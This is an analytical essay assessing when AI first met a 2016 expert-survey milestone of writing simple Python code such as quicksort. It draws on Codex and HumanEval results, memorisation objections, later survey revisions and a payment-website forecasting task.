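GPT-Neo and GPT-J are openly available models whose training text was 8% GitHub code. Codex-S is Codex fine-tuned further on standalone functions from programming competitions and real projects. Codex's score with 100 answers is 70.2% in the paper's abstract and 72.3% in its results table, a difference too small to matter here.

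Codex solves 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 72% with 100 attempts each. The second figure isn't higher because Codex's chance of success varies so much from problem to problem. If every problem had a 28.8% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would solve practically all of them. Codex is almost certain to solve a problem within 100 attempts if its chance per attempt is 17%, but if the chance is 0.5%, it still fails 61% of the time.

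The scores also make it less certain that Codex was first. GPT-J dates from May 2021, two months before OpenAI published Codex, and it solved 11.6% of these problems at the first attempt, so it could probably write a familiar sorting function too.

### Whether Codex got half of them right

The middle reading requires correct final answers on at least half of a varied set of tasks. Neither version of Codex managed that with one attempt per task. Chen and colleagues would expect a strong student who had finished an introductory computer science course to solve more of the problems than Codex did. The scores above 70% don't count, because they rely on the hidden tests to pick out the right answer.

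When Chen and colleagues selected the draft to which Codex-S had assigned the highest average probability, the model's score rose from 37.7% to 44.5%. A better method, which the middle reading allows, would be to run every draft on the worked examples in the prompt and discard the ones that fail.

The Codex paper reported results for this kind of filtering on APPS, a collection of mostly harder problems, each with three worked examples. Codex wrote 1,000 drafts per problem.

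| APPS problems | One answer | One answer that passes the examples | Any of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| Interview | 0.1% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

Filtering achieved 71% to 94% of what a perfect choice among the drafts would have achieved. If the same were true on HumanEval, Codex-S would solve between 55% and 73% of the problems, which is enough for the middle reading. This estimate is rough because Codex-S had 100 drafts per HumanEval problem instead of 1,000, and not every HumanEval prompt has three examples.

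One of the published samples shows why filtering would help. The task is to decide whether a number is prime, which is about as standard an exercise as quicksort. Three of eight random answers from Codex were correct. Four others would wrongly call 1 a prime number, although the docstring gives 1 as an example of a non-prime. The fifth wrong answer was only a note to implement the function later. Running the docstring's examples would have caught all five errors.

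The estimate may also be too high, because HumanEval has few tests per problem and some wrong answers pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) applied stricter tests to the same problems, and models' scores fell by up to 19.3% with one answer per problem and up to 28.9% with 100. A fall of that size would put Codex-S at about half or lower.

Efficiency was a problem mainly on harder tasks. Chen and colleagues set the APPS time limit at three seconds. With 1,000 attempts, Codex solved 3.2% of the competition problems within the limit, and would have solved 5.9% if slow but otherwise correct programs had counted. The limit ruled out almost half of its potential successes on those problems, but only a tenth on introductory ones, where the figures were 25.0% and 27.8%. Speed therefore probably wouldn't have changed the verdict for simple algorithms like quicksort.

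### Later candidates

If the case for Codex seems too weak, there are several later candidates. In August 2021, a month after OpenAI's report, Austin and colleagues at Google tested language models on 974 short Python functions in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. According to *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025), the models had to work from both input-output examples and a description in words, much as in the survey question. By then, more than one leading lab clearly had models that could write short functions from a specification.

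In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which tackled competition problems, a much harder task than quicksort. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) explains that in such systems, the model typically drafts many programs from a description in words, the system can discard any that fail the worked examples, and the chosen program is checked against hidden tests. OpenAI's HumanEval results did not include this selection using worked examples, so AlphaCode is a natural candidate for the first system to qualify if selection must be part of the system.

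ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Between those releases, Levermore scored the survey and judged that AI could write good Python code by February 2023. His date is a cautious choice for the middle reading. It relies on one person's judgement rather than on an estimate of what Codex would have scored with filtering.

### The objection that the models were remembering

Stein-Perlman objected to counting language models because their training data included quicksort. OpenAI trained Codex on hundreds of millions of lines of Python, a significant share of the public code on GitHub.

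Chen and colleagues point to a study in which fewer than 0.1% of generated pieces of code appeared identical to code in the training data. This doesn't rule out a memorized quicksort, because the identical pieces were common expressions and conventions that recur in the training data, and a textbook quicksort is likewise code that recurs. A memorized quicksort with different variable names also wouldn't count as identical.

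Writing the test problems by hand doesn't fully answer the objection because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that the problems are new. Many people must already have written a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, for example.

A better test is to combine familiar steps in new ways. Chen and colleagues took 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character, and strung them together into longer tasks. Codex completed some of these chains, which it could hardly have done by looking up a stored answer. But each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain any number of them. At that rate, Codex would solve a five-step task 16 to 81 times less often than a one-step task.

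Codex could therefore recombine what it had read, though unreliably. This is enough for the lenient reading, under which the source of the code doesn't matter. Under the middle reading, it is a reason to treat the HumanEval score as an upper estimate of how well Codex would do on simple tasks that were truly new.

### Writing programs from examples alone

Removing the description makes it harder for a model to rely on memory. In programming by example, the system is given only inputs and outputs and has to find the function that connects them. Without the word "quicksort" or "sort" in the prompt, the model first has to infer what the function does.

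Li and Ellis tried this with functions on lists of numbers, edits to text such as reformatting dates, and small programs that draw pictures. Language models did poorly without special training. Li and Ellis then fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, an open model already trained on source code. They started with a small set of problems (50 for lists) and had a language model invent many more programs and inputs in the same style. They then ran the programs to get the outputs.

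The fine-tuned model was much better. It outperformed GPT-4 and the best search methods on list problems, and it drew 90% of the test pictures correctly. It solved 82% of the text-editing problems, compared with 33% for FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel.

Still, it almost never found the right program on the first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of drafts, which Li and Ellis checked against the examples, and a typical problem took a few minutes on one graphics processor. It also performed worse when the test problems differed from the training problems. One version solved 76% of a set of difficult text-editing tasks after training on similar ones, but only 59% after training on an easier collection.

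Li and Ellis also tested whether the model was using the examples or simply trying common programs until one fitted. The number of drafts it needed depended more on how probable it rated the right program after seeing the examples than on how common that program was. The model was therefore using the examples, even if it had seen similar code before.

These results don't count against Codex on the middle reading, because the survey's system also gets a specification. But they suggest that language models of the time depended heavily on the words in the prompt. A model told to produce a sorted list can recall a sorting function and ignore the examples, while the strict reading requires it to learn the algorithm from the examples.

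The fine-tuned model's success would not satisfy the strict reading either. Its examples showed only inputs and outputs, and the model had read a great deal of code, very likely including sorting functions. Some of the problems used sorting as a step, but Python has a built-in function for that. Li and Ellis are hesitant to call programming by example "solved". Models have also improved considerably since 2024, so the failures they found may no longer occur.

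Later papers disagree about how good language models are at programming by example. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as particularly well suited to it, while *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* repeats Li and Ellis's conclusion that they are ineffective without fine-tuning. Both papers are commenting on earlier research, so neither adds much evidence.

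Researchers also still use small list problems in DeepCoder's style. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tests systems on programs of up to five steps, with three examples per task and lists of at most five numbers. Several different programs usually fit the same examples, so these tasks are a poor substitute for the survey's task, in which the system has to find quicksort, not just any program that sorts.

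The unlearning experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to the strict reading, but it gave its models problems that called for the algorithm rather than traces of the algorithm running. No published test seems to combine execution traces, Python code and training data known to be free of the algorithm.

### The earliest date on each reading

| Reading | Earliest defensible date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
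| Lenient | July 2021 | Codex, with GPT-J as a possible candidate from May 2021 |
| Middle | July 2021 | Codex-S, if filtering by the prompt's examples would have raised it above half |
| Middle, more cautiously | February 2023 | Levermore's judgement |
| Strict | None yet | No demonstration with traces and clean training data |

July 2021 is the best single date. It is firm under the lenient reading and plausible under the middle one, and the evidence is public and detailed. GPT-J might make the lenient date two months earlier, but its HumanEval score comes from the Codex paper, and a two-month difference doesn't matter for a forecast measured in years.

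We can infer little about what AI can do in 2026 from the blank for the strict reading. The best current models are far stronger than the small ones that Zhao and colleagues tested, and might well reconstruct quicksort from a handful of traces. But their training data almost certainly includes quicksort, so it would be hard to tell whether a model had worked out the algorithm or recalled it.

These are publication dates, but the survey asked about feasibility. Subtracting a year from Codex's date gives July 2020, which looks reasonable because by then OpenAI had GPT-3, had collected the GitHub data and needed no new kind of model. On the lenient reading, the Python task was therefore probably feasible by mid-2020. That date is less certain on the middle reading, because it also depends on the estimate for Codex-S.

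## How early the milestone was met, and why

The median respondent expected the Python task to take ten years, but OpenAI published its Codex paper 5.1 years after the survey. The forecast was therefore about five years too pessimistic, if Codex was the first success and the median is the right forecast to compare it with. Other choices of first success or forecast can reduce the error to a year and a half, and the strict reading makes the forecast too optimistic instead.

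### The lead for each pairing

The midpoint of the survey period was the end of May 2016. Counted from then, the median answers give a date of the end of May 2026, and the aggregate forecast gives mid-August 2024. The last column of the table lists the chance of success by each date. The next part shows how these chances follow from the median answers.

| First success | Date | Lead on the median | Lead on the aggregate | Implied chance by then |
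|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, if feasible a year before publication | July 2020 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 15% |
| Codex | July 2021 | 4.9 years | 3.1 years | 21% |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 3.5 years | 1.7 years | 30% |
| Levermore's cut-off | February 2023 | 3.3 years | 1.5 years | 31% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.2 years | 1.4 years | 32% |
| None yet (strict reading) | after October 2026 | at least 4 months late | at least 2 years late | 52% |

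The first row is arguably the fairest comparison, because the survey asked when the task would be feasible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the date it uses. The second row uses the publication date, so it is safer to claim a lead of five years on the median or three on the aggregate.

The later rows are for readers who doubt that filtering would have raised Codex-S above 50%. They might instead require a model that solves half of HumanEval at the first attempt. *CodingTeachLLM* (2024), a paper on training models to write code, lists scores of 48.1% for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, and 67.0% for GPT-4. By this standard, GPT-3.5 falls just short, and GPT-4 met the milestone 3.2 years before the median forecast and 1.4 years before the aggregate forecast. Requiring 80% would make the date later still.

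On the strict reading, the milestone has not been met, because no system has qualified, and both predicted dates have passed. It is still too early to call the median forecast wrong. Levermore's rule allows a lab a year to build what was feasible on the forecast date, so a demonstration as late as May 2027 would make the forecast correct. It's also possible that no leading lab has tried, since labs have little commercial reason to retrain a large model without its sorting functions.

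### A one-in-five chance

The survey never asked for a probability by July 2021, but the answers imply one. The gamma curve from earlier, which runs close to the median answers, gives this for 5.1 years:

1 − (1 + 5.1/5.96) × e^(−5.1/5.96) ≈ 21%

A straight line between the medians for year 3 (10%) and year 10 (50%) gives 22% by July 2021, so the choice of curve hardly matters here. The aggregate forecast would give a higher figure. Grace and colleagues published only its 50% point for Python, at 8.2 years, but a curve of the same shape through that point gives 28% by July 2021. Averaging many people's curves probably raises the early probabilities a little more.

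Codex's arrival was a modest surprise, since events with a 21% chance happen about one time in five. It is some evidence that the respondents' forecast was too low, but far from conclusive. If a second group of researchers had in 2016 given a 50% chance of success by July 2021, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the second by 50 to 21, or with about 70% confidence.

The forecast is just as compatible with the strict reading, because the same curve leaves a 48% chance that the task would still not be feasible in October 2026. A forecast that allows for both success in 2021 and no success by late 2026 is hard to refute, and for the same reason people in 2016 could learn rather little from it about what to prepare for.

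### The ten-year forecast comes due

Half the respondents were asked how likely each task was to be feasible by set dates, instead of when it would be feasible. Levermore left their answers out of his 2023 review because the earliest of those dates, ten years after the survey, was still three years away. That date has now passed, and on the lenient and middle readings, the Python task was feasible by then.

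But the median probability was 50%, and one outcome can't show whether a 50% forecast was good. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasters, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event occurs.

Forecasts of 50% can only be judged as a group. In AI Impacts' published results, nine of the 32 tasks have a median of exactly 50% within ten years. If the researchers were well calibrated, four or five of the nine should have become feasible by mid-2026. Levermore had already counted six as achieved by February 2023, including the Python task. The three not counted as achieved were translating as well as an amateur, reading aloud like a voice actor, and beating professional testers at every Atari game.

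Luck alone would produce a tally of six or more out of nine tasks about a quarter of the time. If a judge today added translation and reading aloud, the tally would be eight, which luck would produce only 2% of the time. These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but several depend on the same advance in language models, so they tend to arrive together.

### What reviewers concluded in 2023

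Levermore counted ten of the 32 tasks as achieved by February 2023, compared with about nine expected from the researchers' forecasts. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question.

The Python task did a lot of damage to that score. His rounding had left it with a probability of 10%, for a penalty of (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The curve's 24% would have cut the penalty to 0.58. Five other tasks suffered in the same way:

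- building a 3D scene from a short video
- transcribing noisy speech
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions with no definite answer
- explaining a computer's moves in a game

All six had a median forecast of exactly ten years. Under his rules, these six account for about 70% of the total penalty in his table, so the researchers' record is probably somewhat better than 0.21 suggests.

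Levermore also tried making every task arrive 1.5 times sooner than forecast. The score worsened to 0.29, which he took as slight evidence against forecasts much more optimistic than the researchers' own. This is weak evidence about code, because dividing the Python forecast's ten years by 1.5 gives 6.7 years, which is still beyond his cut-off. Under his rounding rule the forecast would stay at 10%, so its score would not improve even though the shift was in the right direction.

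He concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. His table supports the broad pattern. Of the eight tasks that the researchers gave an even chance of being achieved by his cut-off, the four that hadn't been were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly and folding laundry. The evidence on coding is weaker, since only one task on the list required writing code.

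Scott Alexander used a simpler method in *Through a Glass Darkly* (*Asterisk*, June 2023), listing the year AI first did each task next to the year by which the median respondent had given it an even chance. For Python, he gives 2021, against a prediction of 2026. He doesn't name the system, though it was presumably Codex, and he warns that dating such achievements is "hard and subjective".

He judged the whole list "just right", with six tasks predicted too early and six too late. The dates in his table suggest a slightly less even result. The same six tasks that lowered Levermore's score came years earlier than predicted, but eight came late or were overdue. He may have counted misses of a year or less as on time. He found only one task, Angry Birds, still undone after the date by which the researchers had been 90% sure it would be done.

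The two reviews agree on 31 of the 32 tasks, differing only on whether AI could write a good high-school essay. They weren't fully independent, because Alexander discussed several of the judgements with Levermore. Their agreement on Python is still useful, because Zach Stein-Perlman had already objected to counting language models and neither reviewer was persuaded.

"Just right" describes an average in which early and late tasks cancel out, so it does not apply to code alone. Alexander's figures put the Python forecast five years too late, and he became much less impressed with the researchers after he looked at the 2022 survey. Making every coding forecast earlier would not correct the error, because at least one was already too early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports a forecast of 85% by mid-2025 on a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual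 score was 74.5%.

### Public code and bigger models

The best-documented reason the milestone was met early is that OpenAI trained a large model on an enormous amount of public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* compares models of different sizes trained on different amounts of code, so readers can examine the effects of model size and training data separately.

| Model | Parameters | Code in the training text | Solved at the first attempt |
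|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | not trained specifically on code | about 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% | 11.6% |
| Codex | 12 million | fine-tuned on Python | 2.0% |
| Codex | 85 million | fine-tuned on Python | 8.2% |
| Codex | 300 million | fine-tuned on Python | 13.2% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | fine-tuned on Python | 21.4% |
| Codex | 12 billion | fine-tuned on Python | 28.8% |

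The smallest Codex outscored the GPT model in the first row, which had a thousand times as many parameters. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-Neo performed about as well as a Codex 30 times smaller, and GPT-J about as well as one 20 times smaller. Training on code made even small models useful on this test, where size alone achieved almost nothing.

Size mattered too, once the code was there. The Codex models went from 2% to 29% as they grew a thousandfold, and the improvement was smooth. Their average error in predicting the next piece of code also fell steadily, in proportion to

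N^(−0.13)

where *N* is the number of parameters (leaving out the ones that encode the vocabulary). Each tenfold increase in size cut the error by about a quarter. If the models all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, then the largest needed something like a thousand times as much computation as the smallest.

The contribution of growth in computing power between 2016 and 2021 depends on how strictly one reads the milestone. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Judging from the table, a Codex of that size would have solved between 16% and 21% of the problems, and could very likely have written a familiar sorting function. For the lenient reading, what was missing in 2019 was probably a decision to train on code. But even the 12-billion-parameter model needed extra training, and probably filtering, to get half the answers right. This is an inference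 from the trend within one family of models, since nobody trained a Codex in 2019.

Researchers in 2016 did not foresee how early the milestone would be met because they had no reason to think that predicting the next token on enough code would produce working programs. GitHub was already full of Python, as anyone who answered the survey would have known, but the transformer, the network design that GPT models use, dates from 2017. The approach would also have looked wasteful, since, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, Codex needed far more code than a professional programmer sees in a career.

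Another part of the 2016 questionnaire suggests that the respondents did not simply underrate hardware and data. AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if each of several inputs had been scarcer.

| Change over the previous decade | Median estimate of lost progress | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |
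| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a fourfold difference in hardware costs is a bigger change than a halving of effort. But people who thought that more expensive hardware would have halved the field's progress were taking hardware into account. They may have expected the growth in computing to continue without guessing how much it would help AI write code. The figures come from questions about AI in general, so they can't show what the 36 people who answered the Python question thought.

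### Traces, round numbers and small samples

A different possible explanation is the wording of the question. If most respondents had the strict reading in mind, they were forecasting a harder task than the one Codex solved, and the five-year lead comes from comparing two different tasks.

The survey results are compatible with this explanation. The forecast for learning to sort was two years earlier, so respondents apparently saw writing the code as an extra difficulty beyond learning the procedure. But no one recorded what respondents pictured when they answered. A test would give some researchers the question as written and others a version that asks only for Python code from a description in words. An earlier date from the second group would support the explanation. The surveys all used the same wording, so they don't allow that comparison.

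Indirect evidence counts against the wording as the main cause. If the phrase about traces had produced the error, Python should be unusual among the tasks with the same predicted date, but it isn't. Levermore counted six of the fifteen ten-year tasks as achieved by February 2023, when a curve like Python's would predict four or five. The six mostly involve text, speech or images, and include none of the group's physical tasks, such as assembling LEGO and running a race. Large models trained on huge collections of data would produce that pattern, whereas an ambiguity in a single question would affect only Python. The wording may well have added a year or two to the Python forecast, but there is no way to tell from the published figures.

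If many respondents rounded to ten years, they may have been expressing a rough sense that the task was hard but not hopeless, rather than calculating a date. Alexander suspects something similar, noting that respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding ones five to ten, and hard-sounding ones about fifty. If so, there is little point in looking for a specific mistake behind the Python date, because it may not have come from specific reasoning.

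Finally, each framing had only about 18 respondents, so replacing a few of them could have moved the median, though probably not by five years. If only a third of all the researchers would have answered ten years or more, the chance that at least ten out of 18 picked at random would do so, enough to put the median at ten or above, is about 4%. A separate group, asked for probabilities, also gave a 50% chance of the milestone being met within ten years. Chance could equally have lengthened or shortened the lead by a year or two.

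## Why the 2022 and 2023 surveys still put simple Python code in the future

AI Impacts repeated the Python question in the summer of 2022, a year after OpenAI published Codex, yet the aggregate forecast did not reach 50% until about 2027. By October 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date had moved up to about 2025, which was the earliest for any of the 39 tasks but still in the future. Anyone who thought the milestone had been met could have answered "zero years", and Alexander reports that a few people did. Ignorance probably explains some of the lateness in the 2022 forecast, but the survey's method also makes it hard for the aggregate answer to come out as "already done", even when many respondents believe it.

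### Dates that moved both ways

Grace and colleagues plot the 50% dates for tasks on a chart but don't print the numbers. The years 2027 and 2025 come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts that the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours first published in March 2025. Alexander gives the median answer for 2022.

| Survey | Aggregate forecast | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | August 2024 | mid-2026 |
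| 2022 | about 2027 | 2025 |
| 2023 | about 2025 | – |

Between 2016 and 2022, the aggregate forecast moved later by about three years, while the median answer moved earlier by a year. As a result, the aggregate went from being earlier than the median answer to being later. One likely reason is that the aggregate includes people who saw the fixed-years framing, in which the first question is about a date ten years away, so they could not directly give a forecast of three years.

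The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also included the Python task. Researchers in that survey expected many of the near-term milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. But they answered before GPT-3 and Codex existed, so their forecasts can't explain why later respondents still put the task in the future after those models came out.

### How much changed between 2022 and 2023

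Grace and colleagues tested whether the 50% dates had moved between the last two surveys, using only the fixed-probabilities framing. They compared trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the highest and lowest answers. For Python, the trimmed mean fell by 2.52 years, with an interval from −0.65 to 5.69. The interval includes zero, so the fall is not clearly distinguishable from no change. If opinion had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.077).

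Some of the fall may only reflect the passing of time, because the surveys were about 15 months apart and the test appears to compare the number of years forecast in each. Someone who expected the milestone in mid-2025 both times would have answered three years in 2022 and 1.7 years in 2023, a fall of 1.3 years without any change of mind. That would leave about 1.2 years of real change in the Python forecast.

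Changes in the forecasts for other tasks make it more likely that the Python change was real. Seven of the 32 tasks had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. On the chart of nearer-term tasks, only three forecasts moved earlier by more than Python's did. Researchers had become more optimistic in general, and it would be odd if simple code were an exception in the year of ChatGPT.

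### Asking "how many years" about something that exists

Keeping every task from 2016 made the surveys comparable, but asking how many years a task will take suggests that AI can't do it yet. A researcher who had seen Codex write a sorting function might reasonably have concluded that the question was about something harder.

Alexander considered whether this made it an unfair trick question, and looked for tasks to serve as a control group. He found five that nobody had done when researchers answered the 2022 survey and that ChatGPT achieved a few months after it closed. The right answer for these was a few months, but the median forecasts were four, five, five, nine and ten years. Researchers' forecasts could evidently be years too late even when there was no confusion about whether the task had already been done.

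The 2022 Python question mostly tested whether researchers recognized what AI could already do, rather than whether they could predict what it would do next. A researcher who did not foresee ChatGPT could still have known about Codex. The median forecast for Python was three years, shorter than for any of the five control tasks, which suggests that respondents knew AI was close to writing simple Python code.

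Poker is a more useful comparison because the survey described the task in one plain sentence, about playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, with no specification or examples to interpret. In 2019, an AI called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series champion, and Alexander reports that all three people judging the survey's tasks counted this one as met. The 2022 respondents still put it in 2027. They may not have heard of Pluribus, or may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. Either way, they gave a late date for a finished task even though the wording was simple, so the odd phrasing of the Python question can't be the whole explanation.

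If people had named a number of years that sounded right for each task, as Alexander suspects, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The typical date moved three years later, about half as much. The explanation fits Python badly, because its median went from ten years away to three, and it was one of only five tasks whose predicted date became earlier. Researchers had changed their minds about code by 2022, but their forecast was still too late.

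### What the survey does with a zero

Suppose a respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing thinks the task is done and answers 0 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances. The next step is to fit a gamma curve to those answers. Every gamma curve starts at 0% on the survey date, so none can be at 10%, let alone 90%, at year zero. The sum of squared errors is

0.1² + 0.5² + 0.9² = 1.07

for every possible curve. Least squares therefore has no basis for choosing between a curve that reaches 50% tomorrow and one that reaches it in 30 years.

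Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100 million years in 2023 and with the largest number anyone else had given in 2022. They list no similar rule for zero, and zeros are not among the answers they excluded. A curve-fitting program will still produce a curve from answers that include zeros, but the result probably depends on where the program starts searching. Another cleaning rule could have caused a similar problem. When people typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, the organisers subtracted the year of the survey, so anyone who typed "2021" in 2022, meaning that Codex had already done the task, would have ended up with a forecast of minus one year.

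The size of this effect depends on how many people answered zero. Alexander's "a few" suggests it was small in 2022, but it could have been larger in 2023, when more researchers had used these systems.

A bigger problem with the fixed-years framing is that it can't distinguish a respondent who thinks the task is already done from one who is certain it will take eight years. Both should give 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years, and curves with very different 50% dates fit those answers equally well.

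The method can also only treat doubt about the question's meaning as doubt about timing, so even a little of it pushes the forecast later. A researcher who has watched a model write quicksort but isn't sure what "given only" rules out might answer 95% within 10 years and 100% within 20 and 50. An exponential curve through her first answer fits the others almost perfectly, and it reaches 50% after 2.3 years. If everyone in October 2023 had answered as she did, the aggregate 50% date would have been early 2026, slightly later than the survey's actual result.

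### Averaging people who disagree about the present

Even if every individual curve were right, the average could still put the date in the future. Suppose 30% of respondents think AI can already do the task, and the other 70% have exponential curves with a median of five years. After *t* years, the average probability is

0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/5))

The average reaches 50% when 2^(−*t*/5) has fallen to 5/7, which takes 2.4 years. By then the doubters are only at 29%, so they contribute 20 points to the average and the believers contribute the other 30. Nobody in the group would answer 2.4 years, since 30% would say zero and the rest would say five.

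| Share who think it is already done | 50% date of the average |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 years away |
| 10% | 4.2 years away |
| 20% | 3.4 years away |
| 30% | 2.4 years away |
| 40% | 1.3 years away |
| 50% | now |

The 50% date stays in the future until half the respondents think the task is done. In this example, a 50% date in 2025 would mean that between 32% and 41% of the 2023 respondents thought it was done, while the 2022 survey's date would mean that at most 7% did. The whole change could therefore have come from people who tried ChatGPT and became convinced, while the remaining doubters still put it five years away.

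The five-year figure is invented, and other assumptions fit the same dates. The aggregate would look much the same if nobody thought the task was done and the typical forecast dropped from five years to about two. The 2023 chart gives a slight hint of a split between respondents who thought the task was done and those who didn't. For Python, the band from 25% to 75% begins soon after the survey and runs to about 2028. Such a split would produce a fast rise followed by a slow one, as seen here. The individual answers would show directly whether respondents were split, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full anonymised dataset.

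### What respondents probably knew

The 2023 date is consistent with a large minority of machine-learning researchers believing that AI could write a sorting function, or with nearly all of them believing it but leaving some room for doubt about the wording. It therefore doesn't show that most of them thought AI couldn't write one.

The survey's separate sorting task, in which a system learns by itself to sort long lists, is better evidence of what researchers knew. In 2016, the median respondent expected sorting in 2021 and Python in 2026. By 2022, the order had reversed, with Python expected in 2025 and sorting in 2027. In the 2023 aggregate, Python came first and sorting 23rd. The order probably reversed because researchers had noticed that language models could write code.

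The reversal also makes it somewhat less likely that most respondents used the strict reading. Under that reading, a system has to learn the procedure from traces and then express it in Python, which sounds at least as hard as learning to sort, although the sorting task lacks the hints that traces provide. Someone who put the Python task first was more likely thinking of a model like Codex than of a system that discovers quicksort.

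A demanding version of the middle reading explains part of the delay in the 2022 forecasts. Codex failed most HumanEval problems at the first attempt, so a researcher who wanted reliable code could fairly have answered "not yet". Levermore's cautious date of February 2023 was still seven months away. But if systems met the milestone by February 2023, it was already feasible by the survey's definition in the summer of 2022, and the right answer was still zero years. Respondents who said three years may have forgotten the definition of feasible, underestimated how fast the models were improving, or both.

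Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the 2023 date. By October, ChatGPT had been available for almost a year, and nearly everyone publishing at these conferences had probably seen it write Python. The averaging, the missing option for "already done" and doubts about the question could probably produce a date in 2025 even if few respondents were ignorant of what AI could do. These factors explain the 2022 date less easily, because the median answer, which involves no curves or averaging, was also three years away.

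### The dates as evidence that researchers are too cautious

An 80,000 Hours review cites both forecasts as evidence that AI researchers' estimates "have been too pessimistic". In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and in 2023 they expected it in 2025, but the review says AI could "maybe" already do it in 2023 and "definitely" by 2024. It concludes that ChatGPT surprised the experts as much as everyone else. *The case for AGI by 2030* makes the same point about the 2023 forecast slightly more confidently, saying AI could "probably" already write such code at the time.

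By the review's dating, the 2022 forecast was at least three years too late and the 2023 forecast was one or two years too late. Both errors are larger if Codex met the milestone in 2021. In that case, though, the two surveys show how slowly a group's answers came to reflect something that had already happened, not how well the group predicts. The 2016 forecast is better evidence about prediction because the event was still in the future when its respondents answered.

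The review also shortens the task to "simple Python code", leaving out the conditions about readability, efficiency and what the system is given. The full question is arguably stricter, since a program that sorts most lists but mishandles an unusual input wouldn't satisfy it. This helps explain the 2022 forecast, because the systems available that summer were unreliable. It explains the 2023 forecast less well, because GPT-4 could by then solve two thirds of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, and quicksort is easier than many of them.

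Under the strict reading, no system had met the milestone when researchers answered the 2023 survey, and none has publicly met it since. The 2023 forecast can be fully defended only on this reading, but the date it predicted would then be too early instead of too late, and only the 2022 forecast of about 2027 could still turn out to be right.

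## Judging the forecast for building a payment website from specifications

One of the seven tasks added in 2023 is a much larger version of the Python task. Given "a set of specifications", the AI has to build a website from scratch that takes payments, "including the frontend, backend, and secure payment integration, without more input from humans". The frontend runs in the visitor's browser, and the backend is the program and database on the server. Researchers gave this at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. By March 2026, coding agents could probably build a basic version, but no published test appears to show one doing so reliably and securely.

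### When researchers expected it

Grace and colleagues drew this forecast on a chart without printing the 50% date or the range from 25% to 75%, but the order of the tasks narrows the date down. The payment website comes 14th of 39, after simple Python code (about 2025) and before fine-tuning a language model, which also had at least an even chance by 2028, so its 50% date is between 2025 and the end of 2028. Finding a more exact date would require refitting the 250 or so individual answers, which are in AI Impacts' anonymised dataset.

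The gamma curve used earlier for Python gives a rough idea of the range. The table shows that curve stretched to fit two possible 50% dates, with its shape unchanged.

| If the 50% date is | 25% to 75% range | Chance by March 2026 | Chance by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | January 2026 to March 2030 | 27% | 36% |
| October 2028 | August 2026 to October 2031 | 19% | 27% |

These are illustrations, not survey results, and the real range is probably wider because the survey averages many people's curves.

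AI Impacts tested the new questions in interviews with computer science graduate students and others, which may be why the payment website question has no wording as confusing as lists "undergoing sorting". But it still doesn't define "secure" or set a success rate.

### Payment providers and ready-made shops

A judge should allow the site to use an existing payment service. Payment "integration" usually means connecting a site to a provider such as Stripe, a company that processes card payments for other businesses. Processing cards without a provider requires contracts with banks and card networks, which an AI can't get by writing code.

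"From scratch" rules out using a hosted shop, where the selling software already exists and the owner only fills in products and prices. That would skip the exercise, as calling Python's built-in function would have in the sorting task. A person will usually have to open the account with the payment provider, so it is fair to count the account's keys, the passwords that let the site contact the provider, as part of the specifications.

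In a typical purchase, the customer chooses a product and the backend sends the provider a request to set up a payment for the price. The customer types the card number into the provider's form, so the number never reaches the site's server. When the payment goes through, the provider sends the backend a message called a webhook, and the backend marks the order as paid. The site can't rely on the customer's browser to report the payment, because the customer may close it right after paying.

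| Part | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Working pages | A tester can sign up, browse and reach the checkout |
| Stored data | Accounts and orders survive a restart of the server |
| Completed payment | A test card produces one payment of the right amount and one paid order |
| Failed payment | A declined card leaves the order unpaid, and the customer can try again |
| Repeated payment | A double click, or a webhook that arrives twice, produces no second charge or order |
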